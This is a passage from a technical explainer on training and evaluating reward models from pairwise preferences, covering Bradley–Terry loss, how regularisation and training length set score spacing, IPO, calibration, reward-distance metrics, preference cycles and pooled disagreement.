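| Skill-RM, 27B | Generative judge | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 | 86.2 |
| Skill-RM, 122B | Generative judge | 82.9 | 84.2 | 85.2 | 84.1 |

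A small model with a scalar head can therefore compete with much larger judge models, and it scores a response in a single pass instead of writing an assessment.

Most questions in these tests have a right answer. On a benchmark of real human preferences, the standard 8B Skywork model agreed with people 77.3% of the time. Predicting what one person wants is harder still. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports accuracies between about 49% and 75% for a range of scalar reward models, and even the best model in its comparison, Gemini 3 Flash, didn't exceed 76% on any topic. A model trained on pooled comparisons learns one utility for everyone, so when two people disagree, it must be wrong about at least one of them.

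Nearly all of these figures measure how well a model ranks answers. The exception is a small part of RewardBench 2 with questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which have several correct answers. A reward model does well there if the gap between its scores for correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gaps among its scores for the correct ones. The best standard Skywork model scored 81.2 on these questions and the smallest scored 34.0, although it scored 84.4 on safety.

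### What theory guarantees

The convergence theorem mentioned earlier, which Sun and colleagues proved, does cover the gaps. For a network that scores items from a fixed embedding of d numbers, the argument has three steps:

- A large enough network can come close to any utility function that varies smoothly with the embedding.
- If training gets close to the lowest possible loss on n comparisons, the predicted choice probabilities approach the true ones as n grows.
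- Running the sigmoid backwards turns accurate probabilities into accurate utility gaps.

For the second step, apart from constants and logarithms, the bound on the error in the probabilities shrinks in proportion to

n^(−k/(k + d)), where k = (1 + α)β.

Here β measures how smooth the utility is, and α is larger when near-certain choices are rarer. If β is 2, which roughly means that the utility has no sudden changes in slope, and α is 0, then halving the bound takes 4 times as many comparisons with two features and about 2,000 times as many with 20.

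The third step magnifies errors for lopsided pairs. A small error in a probability p becomes an error in the gap about 1/(p(1 − p)) times as large. If the prediction is off by one percentage point, the gap is off by 0.04 when people are evenly split, but by about 0.5 when they choose the better item 98% of the time.

Sun and colleagues say the result recovers the true reward up to an additive constant, but comparisons within a prompt still leave each prompt with its own offset. The theorem also assumes that people choose as the Bradley–Terry model describes and that the embedding stays fixed. But developers usually train the whole language model, which changes the embedding.

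### Training an ordinary classifier instead

Sun and colleagues also question whether the Bradley–Terry loss is necessary. They instead ignore the pairing, label every winning response 1 and every losing response 0, and train a classifier to predict the label from a single response. The predicted log odds are the score. This works with any standard classifier, including decision trees, which don't fit easily into a shared-weight design.

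The classifier learns how often a response wins against its typical opponents. In the running example, with all three pairs equally common, A wins 80.6% of its comparisons, B 50% and C 19.4%. The log odds are 1.42, 0 and −1.42, so the order is right, but the gap between adjacent responses is 1.42 instead of 1.

When answers face opponents of uneven strength, the classifier can even get their order wrong. Suppose A, with a utility of 2, usually faces an answer with a utility of 4 and wins only 12% of the time, while B usually faces C and wins 73% of the time. The classifier then scores B above A, although A has the higher utility. The Bradley–Terry loss takes the opponent into account, so a modest number of comparisons between A and B would correct the order.

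When both responses in every pair answer the same prompt, each prompt has as many winners as losers, so the classifier tends to centre each prompt's responses on a 50% chance of winning. This sets each prompt's offset only by convention, much like setting its average score to zero.

The researchers compared the two methods in more than 12,000 training runs, covering six language models and two datasets of prompts. An existing reward model again supplied the labels, of which between 5% and 38% were wrong. The researchers scored each method by having it pick the best of 500 responses to each prompt and measuring how much this improved the rating from that reward model.

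The classifiers usually did better than the Bradley–Terry loss, and this held for every amount of data from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. The Bradley–Terry loss did better only when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. This is surprising because the simulated errors followed the sigmoid, which is exactly the noise the Bradley–Terry model assumes. With limited data, an accurate noise model evidently matters less than robustness to wrong labels.

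The error rate in raw human data is probably in the range where the classifiers did better. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time, so if their errors were independent, at least 16% of their labels were wrong. Heavy filtering may lower the error rate enough to favour the Bradley–Terry loss. That would fit Skywork's success with it, though nobody has run the same comparison on Skywork's data. Picking the best of 500 responses depends only on their order, so these runs don't show that the classifiers are better at estimating the gaps between utilities.

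## What sets the spacing when the answers rarely conflict

Under the Bradley–Terry loss, conflicting answers stop the gap between two scores from growing. But developers usually collect only one judgement per pair, and Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that one judgement can't show how often people would make that choice.

Even someone who wavers a lot will usually look consistent. If a reader judges each pair of our three chatbot answers once, and the utilities are 2, 1 and 0, the three choices form a cycle only 13% of the time. Some ranking fits all three choices the other 87% of the time, but it's the correct ranking in only 47% of cases overall. When each response appears in just one comparison, as in most reward-model data, cycles are impossible, and giving each response its own score can always fit every choice. A network with shared weights has less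 freedom, but a scalar head with 4,096 weights can still fit any set of choices in 4,096 comparisons if the feature differences are linearly independent.

### Why the loss has no lowest point

Data are separable if the network can produce scores that put every winner above its loser. Doubling those scores doubles every gap, which lowers the loss on every comparison. Suppose a person has utilities of 8, 1 and 0 for A, B and C and never makes a mistake. They pick A over B, B over C and A over C.

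| Scores for A, B, C | Total loss on the three comparisons |
|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.753 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.272 |
| 8, 4, 0 | 0.037 |
| 20, 10, 0 | 0.0001 |
| 8, 1, 0 (the true utilities) | 0.315 |

The loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so no finite scores minimize it. The true utilities also fit worse than 8, 4 and 0. This person always picks B over C, but with a gap of 1 between them, the sigmoid gives B only a 73% chance of being picked.

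Something other than the comparisons therefore has to stop the scores from growing, such as weight decay (a penalty on large weights), early stopping or the network's architecture. Huang and colleagues' network has all three to some degree. Its last hidden layer has bounded outputs, and its training penalizes large weights and ends after a fixed number of passes.

### A worked example

Give each answer its own score, a, b or c, and add a penalty of (λ/2)(a² + b² + c²) to the loss on the same three comparisons. The engineer chooses λ, a positive number that controls the strength of the penalty. At the lowest point the push from the comparisons balances the pull of the penalty:

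- λa = sigmoid(b − a) + sigmoid(c − a)
- λb = sigmoid(c − b) − sigmoid(b − a)
- λc = −sigmoid(c − b) − sigmoid(c − a)

Adding the three equations gives a + b + c = 0. Reversing the list and flipping every sign (replacing a, b, c with −c, −b, −a) leaves the total loss unchanged. Since the penalised loss has only one lowest point, that point must be its own mirror image, so the scores are d, 0 and −d. The first equation becomes

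λd = sigmoid(−d) + sigmoid(−2d).

| λ | d | Predicted chance of choosing A over B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 64% |
| 0.1 | 1.76 | 85% |
| 0.01 | 3.39 | 97% |
| 0.001 | 5.25 | 99.5% |

The true gap between A and B is seven times the gap between B and C, but the fitted gaps are equal for every λ. Utilities of 8, 7 and 0 would have produced the same answers and the same fit. The equal spacing comes from the penalty and from comparing each pair once.

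Changing which comparisons we include changes the spacing, even though the person's tastes stay the same. With λ = 0.1:

| Comparisons | A minus B | B minus C |
|---|---|---|
| Each pair once | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| B and C three times, the other pairs once | 1.55 | 2.59 |
| A fourth answer, ranked between A and B, with each pair once | 3.00 | 1.58 |
| True utilities | 7 | 1 |

Asking this person to compare B and C again reveals nothing new, because they always give the same answer, but it widens the fitted gap between B and C. Adding an item that ranks between A and B also widens the gap between those two. The size of a gap therefore depends partly on how many other items happen to lie between the two being compared.

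### Early stopping and the largest margin

Without a penalty, the length of training sets the scale. If all three scores start at 0 and gradient descent takes steps of size 0.1, the scores stay equally spaced. Each gap is about 2.4 after 100 steps, 4.6 after 1,000 and 6.9 after 10,000. Every tenfold increase in the number of steps adds about 2.3 to both gaps.

In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved a general version of this for linear scorers, whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features. On separable data, the weights grow in proportion to log t, where t is the number of steps, and their direction approaches that of the largest-margin solution. That solution has the smallest weights (by sum of squares) for which every winner outscores its loser by at least 1. In the three-answer example, it gives scores of 1, 0 and −1.

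This is because comparisons with large gaps almost stop affecting the weights. A pair with a gap of 4 affects them about 54 times as strongly as a pair with a gap of 8, so late in training only the pairs with the smallest gaps still change the direction of the weights. The starting point and the step size don't change the limiting direction, provided the steps are small enough. Soudry and colleagues also cite Rosset and others, who showed earlier that weight decay leads to the same direction when the penalty shrinks to zero.

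A large margin may help the network order new pairs correctly, but it isn't evidence about how far apart the person's utilities are. The margin even depends on units, because if an engineer measures length in words instead of hundreds of words, the smallest weights that satisfy the same comparisons produce different spacing.

Reaching the limit also takes a very long time. The loss falls roughly as 1/t, where t is the number of steps, but the error in the direction falls only as 1/log t, so halving that error requires squaring t. The choice of optimiser matters too. In one of Soudry and colleagues' examples, Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, hadn't reached the largest-margin solution after two million passes through the data.

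Much less is proved for deep networks. The theorem applies to the last layer if the layers below stop changing and their features separate the data. It also applies when training adjusts only one layer of a network of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs), if the loss goes to zero and the units eventually stop switching on and off. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) describes a similar result for deep networks without nonlinear units. In a nonlinear network, many different functions can come from equally small weights, and Soudry and colleagues say it isn't clear in general what a preference for small weights implies about the function.

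The growth in scale appears in deep networks. Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier for 4,000 passes, and between pass 50 and the end, the size of its last layer's weights roughly doubled, from 13.6 to 27.5. Its error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but its held-out loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 because it became more confident about its remaining mistakes. So stopping a preference network's training at the lowest held-out loss will produce smaller gaps between utilities than waiting for the best held-out accuracy. Stopping at the lowest loss at least uses disagreement in the held-out answers to set the overall scale.

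### What similar pairs add

Shared features let the network learn about noise from disagreement between similar pairs, even when people judge each pair only once. Suppose 100 pairs of answers differ only in that one answer has an extra correct fact. People judge each pair once and choose the answer with the extra fact 73 times. A model with a separate score for each of the 200 answers could fit every choice with infinite gaps. A linear scorer has one weight for facts, so it must give all 100 pairs the same gap, and the loss is lowest when that gap is log(73/27), or 0.99.

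But it fixes the gap only for the features people disagree about. Add 20 pairs in which one answer has a spelling mistake, and suppose people choose the correctly spelled answer every time. Nothing in the data limits the weight on spelling. With the same kind of penalty on the two weights, the results are:

| λ | Gap for one extra fact | Gap for one spelling mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 3.9 |
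| 0.01 | 0.99 | 5.8 |

The gap for facts reflects people's choices, while the gap for spelling mostly reflects λ. Because the network puts both on the same scale, avoiding a spelling mistake can appear to be worth four extra facts or nearly six, depending on λ, which nobody chose with this trade-off in mind.

How much information is shared depends on which answers the network treats as similar. A flexible network can memorise each pair separately, which makes it behave more like 200 free scores. Sun and colleagues' convergence theorem avoids this by assuming a smooth utility and a network whose size suits the amount of data.

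### How the gaps grow in a reward model

In a language model with a scalar head, the gap could grow because the head's weights get larger or because the two responses' hidden states move apart. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured both in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*. The overall size of the head's weights stayed close to its starting value of 1, while the distance between the hidden states of winners and losers increased throughout training. Penalising only the head's weights would therefore not address the main source of growth.

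Developers usually train for only one or two passes, so the gaps also depend on how quickly each one grows. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) show in *When Distance Distracts* that the size of an update depends both on the network's prediction error and on the distance between the two hidden states. For the head alone, we can calculate the effect exactly: one update widens a pair's gap by

step size × (1 − p) × (distance between the hidden states)²,

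where p is the probability that the network gave to the choice made. If two pairs start with equal scores and one pair's hidden states are twice as far apart, its gap grows four times as much.

This can leave only a small gap between a correct answer and a seriously wrong one. A correct program and a copy with one fatal bug have similar hidden states, whereas a refusal and a harmful answer have very different ones. On RewardBench, an older test of reward models, Xie and colleagues found that the two answers were closest together in reasoning pairs, which also produced the weakest updates.

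Their remedy, NormBT, divides the loss on each comparison by the distance between the two responses' hidden states, relative to a running average. It raised accuracy on reasoning pairs from 75.4% to 80.7% for a reward model built on Gemma 2B, and from 71.7% to 76.9% for one built on Llama 3.2 3B. Accuracy here measures only whether the responses are in the right order. The weight on a comparison doesn't depend on which response is preferred, so NormBT and the ordinary loss would arrive at the same gaps given plenty of conflicting answers and an accurate model. When there are few conflicts, the choice of loss changes the spacing.

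### Same data, different seeds

If training details set part of the score, networks trained on the same comparisons should give different scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?* by changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. They pretrained five copies of a language model at each of three sizes, then trained five reward models from each copy. On held-out summaries similar to the training data, the 25 reward models of the largest size averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

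The reward models agreed much less about which response was best. When two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. Each model also scored the responses it picked well above the scores other models gave them, and larger models had the same problem. Training a policy against one of the reward models increased the disagreement, because the policy moved towards responses unlike those in the comparisons.

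*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models from Gemma 2B on the same data and compared their scores for the same responses. The variance was typically above 3, or a standard deviation of nearly 2. Raising one response's score by 2 would turn an even choice into an 88% preference. Some of the variance could come from harmless differences in prompt offsets, but a further check showed that constant offsets couldn't explain all of it.

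The clearest evidence about spacing comes from Melikidze and colleagues, who trained a reward model with five seeds. Its overall score on RewardBench 2 varied by about 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its score on the questions with several correct answers, where the relative size of the gaps between scores matters, varied by 0.072. Repeating the training with one fixed seed reduced that variation to 0.008, so most of it came from the seed rather than the hardware.

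Agreement between seeds wouldn't show that the spacing is right. In the three-answer example, every run with the same λ gives the same wrong spacing, with equal gaps between the answers.

### Repeated judgements and soft labels

The most direct remedy is to ask several people about each pair. With five judgements, the vote can split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, which correspond to gaps of infinity, 1.39 and 0.41. If people choose A over C 88.1% of the time, all five will choose A in 53% of cases, and even ten people will be unanimous in 28%. Repeats therefore work best for close pairs. They also reduce the number of pairs covered, since 50,000 judgements cover only 10,000 pairs at five each.

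A soft label replaces the 1 or 0 in the cross-entropy loss with the share of votes for A. The loss is then lowest when the predicted probability equals that share, so a 7–3 vote gives a gap of 0.85. Developers can also use a language model's confidence as the soft label, which is much cheaper, but the spacing then reflects the model's confidence rather than the variation in people's choices.

### Label smoothing

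Label smoothing treats every winner as if it had received slightly less than the full vote, for example 90%. A single pair then has a finite best gap of log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. In the three-answer example, the three pairs can't all have this gap, because the gap from A to C is the sum of the other two. The best-fitting scores are 1.63, 0 and −1.63, or 3.91, 0 and −3.91 with 99% instead of 90%. The scores are finite, but the spacing is still equal and the engineer has again chosen the scale.

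Smoothing also weakens the updates. In Xie and colleagues' tests, smoothing lowered average accuracy on RewardBench from 72.3% to 70.0% with Gemma 2B and from 75.2% to 74.4% with Llama 3.2 3B.

### Score centring

Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to combine several reward models' scores by taking the median or a cautious average. Doing so makes no sense if each model has a different offset for the same prompt, so they added a small penalty on the square of the sum of the winner's and loser's scores. This centres each pair of scores near zero and makes the offsets comparable by convention. It doesn't limit the gap between the two scores, because 100 and −100 also add up to zero.

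Hong and colleagues instead penalise the square of a batch's average score, which they expect to restrain extreme scores. They say the penalty pulls each score back in proportion to its size. However, the gradient of the squared average is the same for every score in the batch, so the penalty can shift all the scores together but can't directly bring them closer to each other. Hong and colleagues nevertheless report less variation in the size of the hidden states and a gain of more than 5% on complex tasks in RM-Bench. Xie and colleagues found no benefit on RewardBench, where average accuracy was 72.2% with the method and 72.3% without it.

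### A fixed target for every gap

Infinite gaps do the most damage when a policy learns from the comparisons directly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model. It scores a response by how much more likely training has made it than it was under the starting model. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if one response always wins, the best DPO policy never produces the loser, however strong the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With only a few judgements, a response can win every time by chance even if people would choose it only 80% of the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think ordinary RLHF is less affected because its reward models underfit such one-sided data, which keeps the scores finite. They note that regularising the reward model is an important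 part of RLHF training.

Their alternative, called IPO, replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

loss = (winner's score − loser's score − T)².

The target T is finite, and a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting policy makes it smaller. One experiment compared both methods on three options with one judgement per pair and a consistent ranking, the same pattern as in our example. DPO learned to always choose the top option at every penalty strength, while IPO stayed close to the starting policy when the penalty was strong. All the experiments were this small, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how much it matters for language models.

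For these three comparisons, the squared loss is lowest at scores of 2T/3, 0 and −2T/3. The spacing is again equal, and T sets the scale. The loss also penalises gaps larger than T, even when the order is correct.

Unlike weight decay, the squared loss distorts the spacing even with unlimited noisy answers. The fitted gaps become proportional to differences in average win rate, and a win rate can't exceed 100%. If people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula with utilities of 8, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, and every pair is equally common, the fitted gap between A and B is 2.7 times the gap between B and C instead of 7 times. The spacing also depends on the opponents each response faces. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives a formula for the best IPO policy that includes how often each response appears as an opponent. The loss doesn't constrain responses outside the comparisons. *The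 Importance of Online Data* (2024) gives an example with three responses where the data cover only two, and a policy can minimise the squared loss while moving arbitrarily far from the starting model on the third.

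## Testing what was recovered and diagnosing a poor fit

A network can predict choices well and still get the spacing of the utilities wrong, so no single test is enough. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to, instead of reading its raw score as a utility. Each claim about the scores needs its own check:

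| Claim | Check | What the check requires |
|---|---|---|
| The order is right | Held-out accuracy, rank correlation | New choices, or a known ranking |
| The link and the scale are right | Calibration curve | New choices |
| Some utility fits the choices | Odds along chains of three items | Repeated judgements of the same pairs |
| The spacing is right | Pearson distance correlation | True utilities |

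To see how the checks differ, suppose people choose among the three chatbot answers by the Bradley–Terry formula, with utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and every pair equally common. Four networks score the answers as follows:

| Scores for A, B, C | Accuracy on new choices | Average error in predicted probability | Pearson distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 78% | 0 points | 1 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 78% | 13 points | 1 |
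| 8, 1, 0 | 78% | 13 points | 0.61 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 22% | 56 points | 1 |

Accuracy reveals only the reversed order. The error in the probabilities reveals every fault but doesn't distinguish between them, and the distance correlation reveals only the wrong spacing.

### Accuracy and rank correlation

Held-out accuracy is the share of new comparisons in which the network gives the chosen item the higher score. Even the correct utilities reach only 78% here, because people choose the worse answer 22% of the time. The InstructGPT contractors' rate of agreement suggests that at least 16% of their labels were wrong, in which case no model could match more than about 84% of the labels.

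In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on simulated choices between clips of a robot's movements. When they added noise to the rewards that determined the choices, a Bradley–Terry model's accuracy for a swimming robot fell from 95% to 71%. An accuracy of 71% can therefore result from a poor network, noisy labels or both.

Rank correlation measures how closely the network's ordering of the items matches an ordering known from another source, such as physical measurements. One version, Kendall's tau, is the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in the opposite order. Noise in the human choices doesn't lower the maximum possible rank correlation, but rank correlation doesn't measure whether the spacing between utilities is right. For example, network scores of 2, 1 and 0 have a rank correlation of 1 with true utilities of 8,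 1 and 0.

### Calibration

To draw a calibration curve, we group held-out comparisons by predicted probability and plot how often people made the predicted choice in each group. The network with scores of 4, 2 and 0 predicts 88% for A over B, but people choose A only 73% of the time. The network is overconfident, although the order and relative spacing of its scores are right.

Plotting the observed log odds against the gap in scores makes the fault easier to find. If the sigmoid and the scale are right, the points lie on a straight line with a slope of 1. For scores of 4, 2 and 0, the slope is 0.5, and halving all the scores corrects it. For scores of 8, 1 and 0, gaps of 7 and 1 both correspond to log odds of 1, so rescaling can't help. A smooth bend suggests that the link is wrong. For example, if people follow Thurstone's normal curve and the gaps are correct, the line bends upwards at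 large gaps.

The order in which a dataset lists the winner and loser can distort a calibration curve. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) groups predictions into ten bins, but the preferred item always comes second in its data, so the curves cover only half the range of probabilities. With a shared-weight network, the half-range curve loses no information, because a 30% prediction for one item is a 70% prediction for the other. But an engineer who plotted how often the second item won would get 100% in every bin.

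Good calibration alone doesn't make a network useful. A network that gives every item the same score always predicts 50%, which is perfectly calibrated if the items appear in random order. Errors can also cancel among comparisons with the same predicted probability. Suppose the network predicts 75% for equal numbers of poem pairs and tax-answer pairs, and people make the predicted choice 60% of the time for the poems and 90% for the tax answers. The average is 75%, so the network looks perfectly calibrated. Plotting a separate calibration curve for each kind of prompt would show that their noise scales differ.

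*Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) measures the calibration of Bradley–Terry reward models on RewardBench 2. It excludes two models trained by quantile regression because their outputs aren't the kind of utilities the Bradley–Terry formula requires. Each test question has a correct response, so the results show whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right, but not whether the gaps between its utilities match how often people disagree.

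### Chains of three items

We can check whether odds multiply without a network, by seeing whether the log odds add up along a chain of three items.

The test needs many repeated judgements of each pair. With 200 judgements of each pair in the running example, chance alone can make the sum of the first two log odds differ from the third by about 0.6. The expected rate for A over C is 88%, but any observed rate from 80% to 93% would be consistent with the model. A single chain therefore reveals only large violations, such as Savage's pony and bicycles. To find smaller ones, we can average the squared discrepancy over many chains and compare it with the value expected by chance.

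The pattern of failures can suggest their cause. A wrong link function tends to produce errors in the same direction across all the chains, whereas noise that differs from pair to pair produces errors in both directions.

### Measuring the spacing

Kaufmann and colleagues introduced the Pearson distance correlation alongside a training method that uses indications of how strong a preference is. It is the correlation, across many pairs of items, between the size of the gap in true utility and the size of the gap in the network's scores.

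If the true utilities are 8, 1 and 0, the gaps for A–B, B–C and A–C are 7, 1 and 8. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 have gaps of 1, 1 and 2. The order is perfect, but the correlation between the two lists is only 0.61. (The formal definition draws both items independently, so an item can be paired with itself. With just three items this would raise the figure to 0.83, but in a large collection it hardly matters.)

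The distance correlation ignores the sign of each gap, so it has to be used alongside accuracy. It also ignores scale, so multiplying all the scores by 3 leaves it unchanged. Kaufmann and colleagues tested these properties on 1,000 artificial items. They began with perfect predictions, then reversed the direction of some gaps and shuffled the sizes of others. Reversals had no effect on the distance correlation, while shuffling all the sizes reduced it to about 0. Calibration error got worse in both cases and also changed when they rescaled the utilities.

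They interpret a value clearly above 0 as evidence that a model has learned something about distances, which seems too generous. Shuffling the gaps pair by pair destroys information that a correct ranking would keep, since the gap from A to C has to be larger than the gaps from A to B and from B to C. In the example, scores with the right order and arbitrary equal spacing reach 0.61. A fairer baseline is the correlation for evenly spaced scores in the network's own order. If the network's correlation is no higher than that, its spacing has added nothing to its ranking.

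Real datasets don't include true utilities, so Kaufmann and colleagues suggest training a Bradley–Terry model on all the data and treating its scores as the truth when testing models trained on smaller samples. This works if the full dataset has enough conflicting answers to determine the gaps between utilities. If people judged each pair once and rarely disagreed, the gaps in the full-data model's scores come largely from how it was trained, and a high correlation with those scores may only show that the two networks share a bias.

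### Distances between reward functions

In reinforcement learning, researchers often test a learned reward by training a policy on it and watching what the policy does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) that a good reward fails this test if the policy's training goes badly, and that a bad reward can pass it. If a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the network has learned to rank A first, C second and B last, the policy still goes to A. The mistake appears only when A becomes unreachable and the policy goes to C, the user's least favourite.

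Their alternative, EPIC, measures the distance between two reward functions directly and ignores changes that can't affect which policy is best. One such change is multiplying all rewards by a positive number. Another is potential shaping, which adds a bonus for entering a state and subtracts it on leaving, so that (with an adjustment for any discounting of later rewards) the total added depends only on where the policy started. EPIC removes the shaping by subtracting suitable averages, then computes the correlation ρ between the two resulting rewards. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

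For a reward model that scores a whole response once, the first stage amounts to subtracting each prompt's average score, which removes the prompt offset. In the running example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0 and −1, and utilities of 8, 1 and 0 become 5, −2 and −3. The two centered sets have a correlation of 0.92 and an EPIC distance of 0.20. The fit looks better by this measure than by the distance correlation of 0.61, because EPIC reflects correct order as well as spacing.

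Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret, the reward lost by optimising the learned function instead of the true one. The limit is loose if the moves used to compute the distance rarely include those the trained policies make. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) object that EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on regret under the definition they consider more useful. Their own distances give both. These distances are also unaffected by a third harmless change, which shifts reward between the possible outcomes of an action without altering its expected reward. Two reward functions rank all policies identically exactly when they differ only in these three ways.

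However, we need to know how the environment responds to each action to calculate a STARC distance. EPIC avoids this requirement by averaging over combinations of states that may never follow one another. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that averaging this way means evaluating a learned reward outside its training distribution, where its values are inaccurate.

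All these distances need a true reward, and Gleave and colleagues concede that one is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest grouping reward models trained with different methods or data and trusting the larger clusters more. This helps against independent mistakes but not against shared ones, such as the equal spacing that every penalised network learns from answers without conflicts.

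### Simulating people with a known utility

When no true utility is available, we can assign invented utilities to the real items and simulate choices for the same pairs with the same number of judgements. We then train the network in the usual way and compare its scores with the utilities we assigned.

The most revealing version of this test uses two utilities with the same order but different spacing, such as 2, 1, 0 and 8, 1, 0. If the network returns similar scores for both, the data design doesn't let the network recover the spacing, however accurate its predictions are.

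It is best to simulate more than one kind of chooser, because the link is guaranteed to be right when the Bradley–Terry formula generates the choices. Kaufmann and colleagues used that formula and a drift-diffusion model, in which a simulated person accumulates noisy evidence until it crosses a threshold. They set both to err about 8% of the time. Success in such a test shows only that the method works if people behave like the simulation, so the chains of three are still worth checking on real answers.

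### What training returns when no utility fits

Suppose the odds don't multiply, so that no set of scores can reproduce the choice probabilities. Training still produces scores, and Pukdee and colleagues prove which ones. Apart from a constant and a fixed multiplier, the Bradley–Terry loss is the average, over the pairs people compared, of

p·log(p/q) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

where p is the true probability of a choice and q is the network's prediction. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when q equals p and grows as they separate. With unlimited data and successful training, the network therefore finds the closest Bradley–Terry model in this sense.

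The best-fitting scores depend on how often people compare each pair. Suppose they choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each 70% of the time. If all three pairs are equally common, the best fit gives A, B and C the same score. If people have the same preferences but compare A with B ten times as often as each of the other pairs, the best scores are 0.36 for A, 0 for C and −0.36 for B. The network then ranks A above C, although people choose C over A 70% of the time.

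Bradley–Terry provably holds when winners and losers come from independent sources. Pukdee and colleagues note that the model may fit badly when someone produces the winning response by editing the losing one, because the two are then closely related. Such dependence can be a warning sign, but it doesn't prove a poor fit. When a person picks the better of two given responses, which one wins depends on its opponent, so winners and losers are normally dependent even if the choices follow the formula exactly. The theorem's converse guarantees only that, when Bradley–Terry holds, some independent pair of sources would give the same probabilities.

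An experiment with 16 artificial items shows how a poor fit can escape notice. Pukdee and colleagues started with choices that followed the Bradley–Terry formula, then added small cycles, making A beat B, B beat C and C beat A slightly more often. Each item's total number of wins stayed the same, so the best-fitting scores did too. They trained networks on both versions:

| Comparisons | Error in scores, no cycles | Error in scores, cycles added | Error in probabilities, no cycles | Error in probabilities, cycles added |
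|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 6.9 points | 10.2 points |
| 8,192 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 4.3 points | 8.1 points |
| 131,072 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 2.8 points | 6.6 points |

The scores approached their target equally well in both versions, but the predicted probabilities stayed much further from the true values when there were cycles. Scores that stabilize as data accumulates are therefore not evidence that the model fits.

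### Cycles

An ordinary calibration curve can also miss cycles. In the 70% cycle with equally common pairs, the network predicts 50% for every pair, and if we list the items in each pair in random order, the first one wins half the time. The chain test detects the cycle. The log odds of A over B and B over C are 0.85 each, so those of A over C should be 1.69, but they are −0.85.

A single cycle in a set of one-off answers is weak evidence of circular preferences, since three judgements of the running example form one 13% of the time by chance. With repeated judgements, we can measure the size of the circular part. Suppose people choose A over B 80% of the time, B over C 80% and A over C only 60%. The log odds are 1.39, 1.39 and 0.41. Going round the loop from A to B to C and back to A gives 1.39 + 1.39 − 0.41 = 2.37, and a third of this, 0.79, is the circular part of each pair. Removing it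 leaves 0.60, 0.60 and 1.19. The first two now sum to the third, apart from rounding, and the corresponding scores are 0.60, 0 and −0.60. Bradley–Terry training gives 0.58, 0 and −0.58. The circular part is larger than the gap between neighbouring answers, which is a reason to worry about using these scores as a utility.

Stable cycles can arise when people attend to different qualities in different pairs. Suppose the scores for accuracy, brevity and warmth are (2, 0, 1) for A, (0, 1, 2) for B and (1, 2, 0) for C. If the quality with the largest difference decides each choice, A beats B on accuracy, B beats C on warmth and C beats A on brevity.

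Parhi and Rajkumar (2023) built a model on this idea in which each item has a short list of features, and the outcome of a comparison depends, with some randomness, on the feature that best distinguishes the two items. Three features are enough to represent cycles of any length, though not every possible pattern of preferences. Bradley–Terry is a special case of the model. They trained it with a Siamese-style network, which matched or beat standard methods on artificial and real data. Such a network may predict cycles better, but it doesn't reduce an item to one number, so it can't provide a utility function.

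### When people disagree with each other

A poor fit can also come from pooling people who want different things. Suppose 60% of people prefer A by 1 and 40% prefer B by 10, and everyone always picks their favourite. A wins 60% of comparisons, so the network scores A 0.41 higher than B, even though B's mean utility is higher by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4.

If everyone's choices vary as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the strength of their preferences has some effect on the learned utilities. The people who mildly prefer A choose it only 73% of the time, so A wins 44% of all comparisons and the network gives B a utility 0.25 higher than A's. But raising the minority's preference for B from 10 to 1,000 would change almost nothing, because they already choose B nearly every time.

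*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need it.

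If pairs are drawn uniformly at random, data is unlimited and every item can take any score, pooled training provably ranks items by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. At the lowest loss, an item's predicted wins match its actual wins, apart from the effect of any penalty on large scores. Predicted wins rise with the score, so items that win more often must have higher scores.

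Strength of preference gets lost because an item's Borda count is equivalent to its average percentile across people's individual rankings. The minority's gap of 10 counts only through the number of other items that lie within it. In one simulation, some items are worth either twice their usual value or nothing, with equal probability. The Borda formula then ranks an item with a mean utility of 0.9 level with a reliable item worth 0.4. The trained network's scores followed the Borda counts closely.

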